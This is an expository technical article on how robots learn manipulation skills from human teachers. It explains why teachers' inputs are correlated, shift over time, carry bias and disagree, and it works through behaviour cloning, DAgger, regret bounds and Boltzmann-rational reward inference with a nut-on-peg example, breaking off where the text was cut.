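# Human Inputs to Learning Robots: Why They Change, Carry Bias and Disagree, and What Learning Methods Can Do About It

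## What robots learn from people and what the methods assume

Robot learning from human input is a family of methods in which a robot acquires a skill from people's examples, corrections and judgements. These people are the robot's teachers, and most of them cannot program. Chernova and Thomaz (2014), in *Robot Learning from Human Teachers*, reviewed more than thirty years of such work. They argued that it is useful because every house has its own layout and rules, and no manufacturer can program all of them in advance.

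Suppose a robot arm has to pick up a square nut from a table and lower it onto a square peg. Several teachers, called operators, take turns showing it how by controlling it remotely, which roboticists call teleoperation. The robot records a camera image, its joint positions and the operator's command twenty times a second, so a fifteen-second attempt yields 300 recorded moments. The image and joint positions at one moment make up the state, the command is the action, and the full sequence of states and actions in an attempt is a trajectory.

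### Forms of human input

Operators can also teach the same task without performing it from beginning to end.

| Form of input | What the teacher does | A single data point |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Steers the arm through the whole task | A state and the action that the operator took in it |
| Intervention | Watches the robot try, takes the controls when the nut tilts, then hands them back | A state and the corrective action, together with the moment of the takeover |
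| Evaluative feedback | Presses "good" or "bad" while the robot moves | A state, the robot's own action and a number |
| Preference comparison | Watches two attempts and picks the better one | Two trajectories and a label for the winner |

The forms of input differ in how much information they give the robot and how much effort they require from the teacher. *Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics* (Celemin, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues, 2022), a survey of methods that keep the teacher involved while the robot learns, separates input about how to act from input about how well the robot acted. A comparison takes little effort, but it may carry only one bit of information, and it doesn't identify which of the 300 moves made one attempt better than the other. A "bad" indicates that the robot should not have moved as it did, but not what it should have done instead, so one mistaken "bad"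 can take many further presses to undo.

Learning methods also have to interpret evaluative feedback. When an operator presses "good", a method may treat the press as a reward, as a target for supervised learning, or as a measure of how much better the action was than what the robot currently tends to do (Baraka, Idrees and colleagues, 2025, *Human-Interactive Robot Learning*). The operator has usually not chosen among these interpretations.

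### From recorded input to behaviour

What the robot ends up with is a policy, a rule by which it chooses an action from what it observes. Behaviour cloning is the most direct way to get one. It turns the recorded pairs into an ordinary prediction problem: given the state, predict the operator's action. Training searches for the policy that minimises the loss

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$$

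Here $N$ is the number of recorded pairs across all operators, $s_i$ is the state in pair $i$, and $a_i$ is the action the operator took in that state. The symbol $\theta$ stands for the policy's adjustable parameters, such as the weights of a neural network, and $\pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$ is the probability (for continuous commands, the probability density) that the policy assigns to that action in that state. The logarithm of a small probability is a large negative number, so the loss is high when the policy makes the operators' actions improbable. Celemin and colleagues show that minimising this loss is maximum likelihood estimation of the teacher's policy.

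In one common version, the policy outputs a bell curve of fixed width around a single predicted action. Minimising $L$ then means minimising the squared distance between predicted and recorded actions, so the best prediction for a state is the average of the actions the operators took there. The formula has no term for who supplied pair $i$, on which day, or after how much practice.

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from demonstrations, and the robot can then train on that function. A reward function states numerically what the robot should achieve, for example one point when the nut sits on the peg and a deduction for each collision. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with this function and looks for a policy that collects as much reward as possible, whereas the inverse method looks for a function under which the operators' behaviour makes sense. This is useful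 because a goal may still hold where the recorded movements no longer fit, such as on a higher table. According to *A survey on deep reinforcement learning for human-robot interaction* (2026), the inverse method requires harder computation and assumes that the demonstrator acted optimally. A tired person with a reaction delay does not act optimally. Many methods therefore relax the assumption to Boltzmann rationality, under which people choose better options exponentially more often but don't always choose the best.

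Preference comparisons usually lead to a reward function too, through the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(\tau^1 \succ \tau^2) = \frac{\exp \hat r(\tau^1)}{\exp \hat r(\tau^1) + \exp \hat r(\tau^2)}$$

The left side is the probability that the teacher prefers attempt $\tau^1$ to attempt $\tau^2$, and $\hat r$ is the score the robot learns to give an attempt. If the two scores are equal, the model predicts that the teacher will pick each attempt half the time. If one attempt scores a point higher, the model predicts that the teacher will pick it about 73 per cent of the time, rising to about 88 per cent for a two-point difference. The teacher doesn't need to be able to perform the task, which matters for users such as rehabilitation patients. But the method fits a single $\hat r$ to every answer from every operator.

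### Four assumptions about the source

In their basic form, these methods assume that data are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each sample comes from the same distribution and gives no information about the others. With human teachers, this involves four assumptions: the samples are independent, their distribution stays the same over time (stationarity), they cover the situations the robot will meet, and the teachers agree with one another.

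The state-action pairs within a single demonstration are not independent. Where the nut is now depends on what the operator did a twentieth of a second ago, so 300 pairs from one attempt hold much less evidence than 300 pairs from 300 attempts. Attempts by the same operator are also related, because an operator who tilts the nut to the left on the first try will probably do the same on the tenth. The behaviour-cloning loss is still a proper likelihood as long as each action depends only on the present state, but $N$ overstates the amount of evidence. The robot's own behaviour adds another dependence. Luijkx, Ajanovic and colleagues (2025) point out in *ASKDAGGER* that a policy's past predictions influence the states it meets later, unlike those of a program that labels unrelated photographs.

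A source of data is stationary when its distribution stays the same over time. In the nut task, an operator facing a given state would choose each possible action with the same probability on Friday as on Monday. But people practise, get tired and lose patience, so these probabilities change. People also respond to the learner. Someone who praises the robot on its first day for touching the nut will stop doing so once it can lift the nut, although the action and the state are the same. Celemin and colleagues describe a 2017 method that MacGlashan and colleagues built around this dependence of feedback on the robot's current policy. In physical collaboration, the person and the robot adapt to each other. According to the 2026 survey, this means that the better the robot learns, the more it changes the person it is learning from.

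The coverage requirement, as Chernova and Thomaz state it, is that the data must represent the states and actions that the robot will encounter in future. Teachers, however, choose what to show based on convenience or clarity. If every operator sets the nut down within easy reach of the gripper, the examples differ systematically from the ones the robot needs, which is called sampling bias. Covariate shift is the broader term for any difference between the situations in the training data and those the policy meets when it acts. Sampling bias can cause it, and so can a skilled operator who shows everything except mistakes. This operator's demonstrations never include a nut jammed at an angle on the peg. Because the robot's predictions are imperfect, it will eventually jam one, and it will have no example of how to free it.

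One error by a cloned policy can lead to the next. The DAgger algorithm counters this by collecting the teacher's actions in states the robot itself has reached. Tasks with contact are particularly vulnerable to these errors, since a small deviation in a stiff peg's position causes a large deviation in force. According to *A survey on deep reinforcement learning for human-robot interaction*, a cloned policy therefore tends to fail abruptly at the moment of contact.

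Finally, pooling the operators' data assumes that they all pursue the same goal in the same way. Operators may share a goal but use different methods, with one gripping the nut by its left edge and another by its right. Researchers call actions multimodal when the data contain two or more distinct good actions for the same situation. Operators may also have different goals. For example, one may care about speed and another about never scratching the peg, so they rank the same two attempts in opposite orders. Baraka and colleagues expect such conflicts wherever several people have a stake in the robot, such as the company that provides it and the customer who uses it.

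### Which errors more data will cure

Engineers often call all of this noise and collect more demonstrations. Whether that helps depends on the kind of error. Suppose that the operators release the nut with a random error whose standard deviation is $\sigma$, that a misleading camera angle makes all of them release it too far to the right by an amount $b$, and that the robot learns the average of $n$ independent demonstrations. The expected squared error of what it learns is

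$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

If $\sigma$ is 4 mm and $b$ is 5 mm, the typical error (the square root of the expression) is 6.4 mm with one demonstration. It falls to 5.0 mm with a hundred demonstrations and stays there even with a million. If the nut has 2 mm of play around the peg, the robot keeps missing. More demonstrations average out the random error but not the bias, because each one repeats it. Demonstrations from a second camera position might remove the bias, so it matters where the additional data come from.

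An operator's errors can also drift over time. If an operator's offset falls steadily from 5 mm to 1 mm over a week, the average is 3 mm, which matches the operator's midweek performance but is worse than the latest demonstrations. Giving more weight to recent data would help in this case, but it would do harm if the operator were getting worse from fatigue. The robot's record of states and actions does not show the cause of the drift.

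When demonstrators disagree, the average of their actions can be worse than any one of them. If half the operators grip the nut 3 cm to the left of its centre and half 3 cm to the right, a policy that predicts the mean lowers the gripper over the hole, where there is nothing to hold. More demonstrations in the same proportions only bring its prediction closer to that mean. The averaging causes this harm, so a policy that can give high probability to two separate actions can keep both grips and does improve with more data. Disagreement about the goal is harder to handle this way. When half the comparisons favour the fast attempt and half the gentle one, the Bradley–Terry model fits best with equal scores, so the robot learns to treat the two as equally good, although every teacher prefers one.

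Some disagreement is only apparent. Chernova and Thomaz note that a teacher may act on information that the robot's sensors don't record. For example, an operator who leans over to look behind the peg may have a good reason to grip on the left or right, but the choice will look arbitrary in the data.

Sorting real teaching into these categories is an unsolved problem. Baraka and colleagues list as an open question how a robot could distinguish poor teaching from errors in its own model of what the user wants. There is reason to think that much of the variation has a pattern. *Teaching is a Process* (Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens, 2026) argues that it follows from what teachers notice and what they are trying to achieve. However, the study's 34 participants did not teach a robot; they watched videos of robots learning and wrote down how they would help.

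### How the assumptions came into question

By 1995, researchers had begun to doubt that human teachers were ideal. Chernova and Thomaz report that Kaiser and colleagues listed five ways a demonstration could fall short that year: unnecessary actions, incorrect actions, unmotivated actions, a scenario too limited to generalise from, and a wrong intention. Kaiser and colleagues responded by working out when to discard a demonstration. Nearly two decades later, Chernova and Thomaz found that methods for learning movements still made the "big assumption" that demonstrations accurately represent the skill, and that almost none had been tested with untrained users. They also found discarding data unsatisfactory, because even a failed attempt to place a nut holds some information about how to place it. Their book also describes an early experiment with a computer game in which teachers changed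 their demonstrations after watching the learner play, which was evidence against assuming that a teacher's behaviour stays fixed.

The standard mathematical models have usually treated the teacher as unchanging. Celemin and colleagues, for example, represent the teacher by a feedback function, which gives the teacher's response to whatever the robot has done. They acknowledge that this function can evolve as the teacher's understanding of the task changes, but they hold it constant "for simplicity", which is reasonable in a survey that compares many methods. Baraka and colleagues were more critical in 2025. In a paper that grew out of three workshops, they object that current algorithms often treat teachers as "static, reliable sources of information", and they call variation in teaching a critical roadblock to using learning robots outside the laboratory.

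*A survey on deep reinforcement learning for human-robot interaction* argues that human adaptation simultaneously breaks the assumptions behind learning from demonstrations, models of the human as a partner with a stable policy, and statistical safety guarantees. An engineer who combines two such methods would then get less protection than their separate test results suggest. This argument rests on how the methods work, not on measurements, and it overstates the role of adaptation. Two operators who have never adapted can still spoil a policy cloned from their demonstrations if one has always gripped the nut on the left and the other has always gripped it on the right.

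## What theory says when the data are not independent or the teacher changes

Suppose six operators each record 50 demonstrations of the nut task. These 300 demonstrations contain less evidence than 300 demonstrations by 300 people would, because each operator's habits recur in every attempt. A standard formula from survey statistics gives a rough estimate of how much less.

### How much evidence correlated demonstrations contain

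Take one measurable feature of a demonstration, such as the height at which the operator releases the nut. Let $\sigma^2$ be its variance over all demonstrations and $\rho$ the correlation between two demonstrations by the same person. If people differ only in their habitual height, $\rho$ is the share of the variance that comes from differences between people. When each person gives $m$ demonstrations, the sum of that person's values has variance $m\sigma^2 + m(m-1)\rho\sigma^2$, and the second part comes from the correlated pairs. The average over all $n$ demonstrations therefore has variance

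$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\bigl[1 + (m-1)\rho\bigr]$$

The average of $n_{\text{eff}}$ independent demonstrations would have variance $\sigma^2 / n_{\text{eff}}$. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

With $n = 300$, $m = 50$ and $\rho = 0.1$, the dataset is equivalent to about 51 independent demonstrations. Even at $\rho = 0.02$, which few engineers would notice in a plot, it is equivalent to about 152.

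The formula also implies that recruiting more operators helps more than extending sessions. At $\rho = 0.1$, if the same six operators record 100 demonstrations each instead of 50, the effective number rises only from 51 to 55, and it can never exceed 60 however many they record. Twelve operators with 50 demonstrations each bring it to about 102.

These figures apply to the average of a single quantity, but a policy is a rule covering many situations. Operators may differ a lot in which side they approach the peg from and hardly at all in how they cross the empty space above the table, so the same dataset can be equivalent to 20 independent demonstrations of the approach and 250 of the crossing. The formula illustrates the problem, but it doesn't give the number of demonstrations a policy needs.

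Dependence between samples within a single trajectory has a similar effect. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) point out that the standard bound on a cloned policy's prediction error shrinks with more trajectories but not with longer ones. In the worst case, the extra samples in a longer trajectory add no information.

### Why small errors can compound

The robot's own actions create a further dependence, and its cost can grow with the square of the task's length. To see why, let a task have $T$ steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and let a cloned policy choose a wrong action with probability $\epsilon$ in the states that the operator visits. The probability that the first mistake happens at step $t$ is at most $\epsilon$. After that mistake the robot may be in a state that no demonstration covers. Assume the worst, that it pays the full cost at step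 $t$ and at every later step, $T - t + 1$ steps in all. The expected extra cost is then at most

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \epsilon\,(T-t+1) = \epsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2}$$

If $\epsilon$ is only an average over the steps and the mistakes cluster near the start, the total can approach $T^2\epsilon$. Ross and Bagnell proved this bound in 2010.

For a fifteen-second attempt with 300 steps and one mistake per thousand steps, the sum is about 45 lost steps. Doubling the length to 600 steps raises it to about 180. If one mistake had no effect on the next, the expected number of mistakes would only double, from 0.3 to 0.6.

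Ross and Bagnell also constructed a problem in which the quadratic growth occurs, so no proof can remove it without further assumptions. However, the derivation assumes that the robot never recovers from a mistake. If a nut slips slightly but still slides onto the peg, the slip adds far less error than the bound allows.

### DAgger and its guarantee

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a way to give the robot examples of recovery. Their algorithm, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), works as follows:

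1. The teacher demonstrates the task, and the robot trains a first policy on the demonstrations.
2. The robot runs its current policy and records the states it reaches, including those that follow its own mistakes.
3. The teacher labels each of these states with the action that he or she would have taken there.
4. The robot adds the labelled states to all earlier data and trains a new policy on the whole set.
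5. After repeating steps 2 to 4 for $N$ rounds, the engineer keeps the policy that does best in validation.

In an optional variant, the teacher controls the robot for a fraction of the steps during data collection, and this fraction must shrink towards zero. The teacher's control keeps a poor early policy from filling the dataset with states that a better policy would never reach.

The guarantee depends on how much one wrong action costs if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. Call the largest such cost $u$. After enough rounds, at least one of the trained policies satisfies

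$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + u\,T\,\epsilon_N + O(1)$$

where $J$ is the expected total cost of an attempt, $\pi^*$ is the teacher's policy, $\hat\pi$ is the robot's, and $O(1)$ is a term that does not grow with $T$. The remaining symbol, $\epsilon_N$, is the average error of the best single policy on all the states that the robot collected. If the teacher can free a jammed nut within ten steps, $u$ is about 10 and the extra cost grows in proportion to $T$. But if a wrong move sends the nut off the table, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the quadratic growth returns.

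The proof by Ross and colleagues assumes a strongly convex loss, meaning one that curves upwards at least as steeply as some parabola in the policy's parameters. It also requires on the order of $u^2T^2$ rounds when each round has only a few attempts. For $T = 300$ steps and $u = 1$, that is on the order of 90,000 rounds, ignoring constant factors.

DAgger needed far fewer rounds in practice. Ross and colleagues tested it on a kart-racing game in which a human expert supplied the correct steering for each image and the kart could fall off the track. Each round was one lap of about 1,000 data points. A controller cloned from the expert's own laps did not improve with more laps, because they were nearly all alike and contained no recoveries. With DAgger, the controller stopped falling off after 15 rounds. The test used one track and a simple linear controller, so it demonstrates the mechanism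 but gives little evidence of how large the benefit is elsewhere.

The same gap in the data appeared in a second game, where the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The cloned controller often ended up pressed against an obstacle and stayed there, because it had no example of how to get free.

Step 3 is demanding for a human teacher. Luijkx and colleagues object that DAgger needs continuous input from the teacher and that letting an unfinished policy run can be unsafe. The guarantee also assumes that the teacher's label for a given state is the same in round 15 as in round 1. Methods in which a person takes over only when necessary reduce the work, but which states receive labels then depends on the person's judgement.

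### When task length matters less than expected

For more than a decade, the quadratic bound was the main theoretical argument for DAgger over plain behaviour cloning. Foster, Block and Misra showed that this argument is weaker than it seemed. They analysed whole attempts rather than adding up mistakes step by step. If $R$ is the most reward an attempt can earn, an attempt that goes wrong loses at most $R$, however many mistakes it contains. The robot's shortfall is therefore at most $R$ times the probability that it departs from the teacher anywhere in the attempt.

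They then proved that the logarithmic loss, the same loss $L(\theta)$ that ordinary behaviour cloning minimises, controls that probability regardless of the attempt's length. If the teacher always takes the same action in the same state, the shortfall with at least 95 per cent confidence is at most

$$\frac{8R\,\ln(40\,|\Pi|)}{n}$$

$n$ is the number of demonstrations and $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate policies that training selects from. The task's length does not appear in the formula, and if the only reward is one point for a nut on the peg, $R$ stays at 1 for tasks of any length. With a million candidates and 300 demonstrations, the bound is 0.47, so a robot taught by an operator who always succeeds would succeed at least 53 per cent of the time. A neural network has far more than a million possible settings, so the formula is more useful for showing how the error scales than for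 predicting a success rate.

The result requires that the candidate policies include the teacher's (realisability) and that the robot's policy use the same parameters at every step, as nearly all robot policies do. Foster and colleagues also proved that, under these conditions, no method can improve on the scaling in general. In their example, which has two states and two actions, even a method that queries the teacher as it learns has a shortfall proportional to $T/n$ when every step carries reward.

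This is consistent with the kart experiment. A linear function of a 25-by-19-pixel image probably cannot reproduce a human driver's steering, so the game falls outside the theorem's conditions. Foster and colleagues expect DAgger-like methods to help when the policy class is wrong for the task, and they consider the usual theoretical assumptions too coarse to explain those benefits.

Human teachers vary from one attempt to the next, and this changes the result. With a varying teacher, the shortfall can shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ instead of $1/n$, so halving it takes four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many. The bounds imply the following increases in the number of demonstrations for a task of twice the length, if the robot is to stay within the same total shortfall:

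| Teacher | Reward only for finishing | Reward at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Always acts the same way in the same state | No increase | 2 times as many |
| Varies | No increase | Up to 4 times as many |

In the worst case, even methods that query the teacher cannot avoid the quadratic growth in the last cell. The growth drops to a factor of two when a single action can change the outcome only by a limited amount.

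Variation in the teacher's style that doesn't affect success does no harm in this analysis, provided that the policy can represent it. The bound depends on the variance, summed over the steps, of how much better or worse the teacher's chosen action is than the teacher's average result from that state. This variance increases if an operator sometimes releases the nut carelessly, but not if the operator grips it sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right with equal success.

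Foster and colleagues tested their predictions on simulated walking and an arcade game, using experts they had trained with reinforcement learning. As the tasks got longer, the learner's shortfall relative to the achievable reward stayed level in walking and fell slightly in the game. None of the experts was human, and each dataset came from a single unchanging policy. Fifty attempts from each of six people do not meet that assumption. The formula treats them as $n = 300$ independent demonstrations, but attempts by the same person share that person's habits, so together they provide less evidence than the formula assumes.

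### Continuous actions

The argument about whole attempts counts any difference between the robot's action and the teacher's as a departure. That makes sense for button presses, but a velocity command can take any value in a range, and a policy that outputs a single number will almost never match the teacher's command exactly. It therefore departs on the first step of nearly every attempt, and the bound becomes useless for a teacher who always gives the same command in the same state. The analysis then has to track how the size of an error changes over time.

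A one-line model shows what can happen. Let $e_t$ be the arm's distance from the operator's path, and let the policy add a new error $\eta$ at each step:

$$e_{t+1} = a\,e_t + \eta$$

The factor $a$ combines the arm's physics with the policy's response to being off the path. Suppose $\eta$ is 0.01 mm. If $a = 0.9$, the policy steers back and the distance from the path levels off at 0.1 mm. If $a = 1.05$, each deviation grows by 5 per cent per step, and after 100 steps (five seconds) the arm is 26 mm away.

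Demonstrations that all follow nearly the same path contain almost no information about $a$, because they don't show what the operator does when the arm is elsewhere. A cloned policy can therefore fit the data very closely and still push the arm further from the path. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025), Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie proved that for some problems, even though the system itself dampens disturbances and the expert is smooth and consistent, the error of any smooth, deterministic policy learned only from the expert's data grows exponentially with the task's length. More complicated policies can avoid this growth, for example those that use past observations or choose actions at random in a way that depends strongly on the state. Demonstrations that spread widely enough around the path can also prevent it.

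This is a worst-case result. Foster and colleagues found no such growth in their simulated walker, which also takes continuous commands. Together, the two results suggest that the danger depends on the task and on how varied the demonstrations are. Demonstrations in which the operator recovers from a few bumps may be more useful than repetitions of a perfect movement.

### How averaging turns two good plans into a collision

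The results so far assume one teacher with one policy. Suppose instead that the operators disagree, as with the two grips on the nut, and that a post stands between the arm and the peg. Half the operators steer 30 degrees to the left of it and half 30 degrees to the right. A policy that outputs a single angle $a$ and trains on squared error minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(a+30)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(a-30)^2 = a^2 + 900$$

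The loss is lowest at $a = 0$, which leads straight into the post. It is 900 there, compared with 1,800 for copying either group perfectly, so minimizing the loss produces a collision even though both groups' routes are safe.

An uneven split may not help. If 80 per cent of the operators go left, the best single angle is 18 degrees to the left, and the arm still hits a post that takes 20 degrees to clear. An engineer who looked only at the loss might not notice, because shaky hands could produce a loss of the same size.

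Even a policy that can represent both routes may fail if it is memoryless, meaning that it chooses each action from the current observation alone. Suppose the arm has to move in one direction for five steps before the camera can register any displacement. During those steps the observation is the same for both routes, so the policy chooses left or right anew at each step, with equal probability. The chance that all five choices agree is one in sixteen, so the arm usually wavers in front of the post, something no operator ever did.

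Each operator may well have acted on the current state and a plan made at the start. Pooling the recordings hides the plan, so the next action in the pooled data depends on the previous action as well as on the observation. No memoryless policy can reproduce these trajectories, so realisability fails however large the network is. The problem comes from what the robot can observe. If the camera registered the first millimetre of movement, every example from just left of centre would continue left, and the policy would do the same. Giving the policy a short history or having it commit to several actions at once has a similar effect. A label for the operator can also help if each operator always uses the same side.

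### Two ways to measure success against a moving target

Teachers may also change their minds or their skills while the robot is learning. The theory of online learning suits this case, because it allows each round of training to have a different loss. In round $i$ the robot runs the policy with parameters $\theta_i$, the teacher labels the states it reached, and the labels define a loss $f_i$. Regret is the amount by which the robot's total loss exceeds that of some standard of comparison. Static regret compares the robot with the best single policy for all $N$ rounds together:

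$$R_S = \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i(\theta_i) - \min_{\theta}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i(\theta)$$

Dynamic regret compares it with the best policy for each round separately:

$$R_D = \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i(\theta_i) - \sum_{i=1}^{N}\min_{\theta} f_i(\theta)$$

Theorists call a regret sublinear when it grows more slowly than $N$, so that the average per round goes to zero.

A robot can have zero static regret while its dynamic regret keeps growing. Suppose an operator releases the nut at a height of 0 cm on odd days and 2 cm on even days, and the loss is the squared difference in height. A robot that always chooses 1 cm, the best fixed height, has zero static regret. But it never matches the operator, and its dynamic regret grows by 1 cm² per day.

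DAgger's original guarantee concerns static regret, which compares the learner's policies with the best single policy across all the situations met in training. Lee, Laskey and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamic Regret Convergence Analysis and an Adaptive Regularization Algorithm*, consider this guarantee too weak for robots even when the teacher never changes, because the states change whenever the policy does. Early policies reach situations that no competent policy would, and these still count in the average. The best single policy for this mix of situations may itself be poor, so low regret against it guarantees little. A car with low static regret could still be bad at avoiding collisions, even if it stays in its lane well.

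Low dynamic regret would be more reassuring, but no algorithm can guarantee it in general. Lee and colleagues give the example of a target that jumps to a random point between −10 and 10 in every round. Any learner's expected squared error is at least 33 per round, while a policy chosen after seeing the target would have zero error.

There is some hope for robots because the states they reach usually change gradually as the policy changes. Let $\beta$ measure how strongly a policy change affects the next round's loss by changing the states the robot reaches, and let $\alpha$ measure how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. Lee and colleagues prove that the best policy for the next round moves at most $\beta/\alpha$ times as far as the robot's policy just moved. When this ratio is below 1, the best policy moves less than the robot's policy did, and DAgger converges.

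The ratio also determines how fast the guaranteed average dynamic regret falls. At 0.5 or below, it falls roughly in proportion to $1/N$. At 0.9 it falls only as $N^{-0.2}$, so halving it takes 32 times as many rounds. Engineers can increase $\alpha$ by choosing a different loss, but $\beta$ depends on the robot and its surroundings. $\beta$ is probably large near contact, where a small change in the policy decides whether the nut jams.

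### A theorem for teachers who settle down

Lee and colleagues assume a fixed teacher, but Balakrishna, Thananjeyan and colleagues (2019) let the teacher change in *On-Policy Robot Imitation Learning from a Converging Supervisor*. One motivating case is a person who is new to the teleoperation interface and improves with practice. They represent the teacher as a sequence $\psi_1, \psi_2, \dots, \psi_N$, with one rule for labelling states in each round. The robot receives only the current teacher's labels, but the theorem measures its performance against the labels that the final teacher $\psi_N$ would have given.

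Let the loss be the average squared distance between the robot's action and the label. Let $\delta$ be the greatest possible distance between two actions, and let $g_i$ be the average distance between the round-$i$ labels and the final teacher's labels on the states visited in round $i$. Then

$$\text{Regret against } \psi_N \;\le\; \text{ordinary regret} + 4\delta\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i$$

where ordinary regret uses each round's own labels. The inequality holds for static regret and for dynamic regret.

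The proof is short. Take a robot action $x$, an early label $p$ and a final label $q$. Replacing $p$ by $q$ changes the squared error by

$$\|x-q\|^2 - \|x-p\|^2 = \bigl(\|x-q\| - \|x-p\|\bigr)\bigl(\|x-q\| + \|x-p\|\bigr) \le 2\delta\,\|p-q\|$$

because the first bracket is at most the distance between the labels and the second is at most $2\delta$. The proof needs this replacement once for the robot's policy and once for the policy it competes against, which gives the factor of 4.

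If the gaps $g_i$ shrink to zero, their average does too, and the teacher's early mistakes eventually stop mattering. An algorithm with sublinear ordinary regret then also has sublinear regret against the final teacher. DAgger meets this condition for static regret when the loss is strongly convex. For dynamic regret, the robot's trajectories must also change gradually with its policy.

"Eventually" can be a long time. Suppose that the gap in round $i$ is $\delta/\sqrt{i}$, so the teacher is twice as close to the final labels in round 4 as in round 1. The gaps then add up to about $2\delta\sqrt{N}$, and the extra term per round is about

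$$\frac{8\delta^2}{\sqrt{N}}$$

After 100 rounds this term is $0.8\,\delta^2$. Since no squared distance can exceed $\delta^2$, the guarantee rules out almost nothing. The term falls to $0.1\,\delta^2$ only after 6,400 rounds. A constant gap $c$ is worse, because it leaves a term of $4\delta c$ however long the training lasts.

But the bound is often much too pessimistic. If the robot's commands span 10 cm and the teacher's current labels differ from the final ones by 5 mm, the extra term is 20 cm². A robot that reproduced the current labels exactly would have a squared error of only 0.25 cm² against the final labels, which is 80 times smaller. The bound is loose because the theorem must hold for the worst combination of policy and labels, and real teaching may be far from that case.

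DAgger wouldn't reproduce the teacher's current labels, because it keeps all the old ones. If the robot met a single state repeatedly and the teacher's errors always pointed the same way, DAgger would learn the average of all labels so far. If the label in round $i$ is $\delta/\sqrt{i}$ away from the teacher's final label, then after 100 rounds that average is nearly twice as far from the final label as the latest label is. Discarding early labels would reduce the lag but leave fewer labels to average out random error.

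### Whether real teachers meet the conditions

Strong convexity is a condition on the learning method, not on the human teacher. Linear regression with a penalty on large parameters satisfies it, but neural networks do not. Balakrishna and colleagues trained both kinds of policy in simulation and a neural network on a surgical robot. The networks also followed their teacher well, which suggests that the condition matters less in practice than it does for the proof.

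The conditions on the teacher are harder to accept. In all of these experiments, the teacher was a planning algorithm that improved as it gathered data about the robot's movements. The results show that a robot can follow an improving program, but give no evidence about how quickly a person's labels stabilize.

The theorem treats the teacher in each round as a fixed rule with one action per state. But a person who labels the same image twice will usually give two slightly different answers. If the differences are small and random, the person's average answer can serve as the rule and the rest can be treated as noise. This does not work for someone who alternates between steering left and right of the post, because the average answer steers into it.

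Convergence is plausible for a newcomer to the controls, whose skill may level off after some practice. It is less plausible for an operator who gets tired, because the gap may widen again towards the end of a session. It fails when two operators with different habits alternate, because the gap between them persists and the "final teacher" is the operator who worked the last shift.

A teacher who reacts to the robot poses a different problem. The game players described by Chernova and Thomaz changed their demonstrations after watching the learner play. Such teachers' labels settle only if the robot's behaviour does, but the theorem's proof that the behaviour settles relies partly on assuming that the labels do.

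Balakrishna and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee requires only that the teacher's behavior settle, but that the robot will perform well only if the teacher settles on good actions. An operator who gradually adopts a convenient but clumsy grip meets every condition of the guarantee, and a robot with low regret will learn that grip.

An engineer could measure the gap directly by showing the same recorded states to the same person at intervals and comparing the answers. The states would have to come from the robot's own attempts, because $g_i$ refers to those.

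## What theory says when the teacher's bias is unknown

A robot can imitate its teacher closely and still learn the wrong thing, because people don't always act in ways that serve their goals. Suppose an operator misjudges depth through the camera and always releases the nut 2 cm too high. Inverse reinforcement learning could correct the error by inferring the height the operator wanted, but only if the robot has a model of how the operator's actions relate to the goal.

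### The Boltzmann-rational model

The usual model is Boltzmann rationality. Let $\Xi$ be the set of trajectories that the teacher could have shown. The probability that the teacher shows trajectory $\xi$ is

$$P(\xi) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(\xi))}{\sum_{\xi' \in \Xi} \exp(\beta\, r(\xi'))}$$

where $r(\xi)$ is the teacher's reward for that trajectory and $\beta \ge 0$ sets how reliably the teacher picks the better ones. At $\beta = 0$ the teacher picks at random. As $\beta$ grows, the teacher almost always picks the best. With two trajectories and $\beta = 1$, the formula is the Bradley–Terry model.

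Suppose an operator can insert the nut gently or quickly, prefers the gentle way, and chooses it 70 per cent of the time. The model then gives

$$\beta\,\Delta r = \ln\frac{0.7}{0.3} \approx 0.85$$

where $\Delta r$ is the difference in reward between the two ways. The operator may care a good deal about gentleness and be careless ($\Delta r = 0.85$, $\beta = 1$), or care very little and be precise ($\Delta r = 0.085$, $\beta = 10$). A thousand more choices would determine the product more exactly, but they would not separate the factors.

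This ambiguity is often harmless, because multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change which trajectory is best. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that, in general, a teacher who is more or less random than the robot assumes acts exactly like a teacher with a rescaled reward. The ambiguity matters when an engineer adds a reward term with its own scale, such as a fixed penalty for motor wear, or when $\beta$ varies within the data. If practice doubles the operator's $\beta$, the share of gentle insertions rises from 70 to about 84 per cent. A robot that assumes a constant $\beta$ will infer that the operator now cares twice as much about gentleness.

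The model's second weakness is that it treats every error as noise, when real errors often lean in one direction. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. The student may have underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. Anyone who knows how people plan will choose the first explanation, but assuming that errors are random gives no reason to prefer it.

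### Why behaviour does not determine the goal

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what a robot could infer if it assumed nothing about the kind of bias a person has. They describe the person by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which is a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains the person's skill, false beliefs and bad habits. The robot has to recover $R$ from the policy $\pi = p(R)$. They assume the robot knows $\pi$ perfectly, so watching longer would not help.

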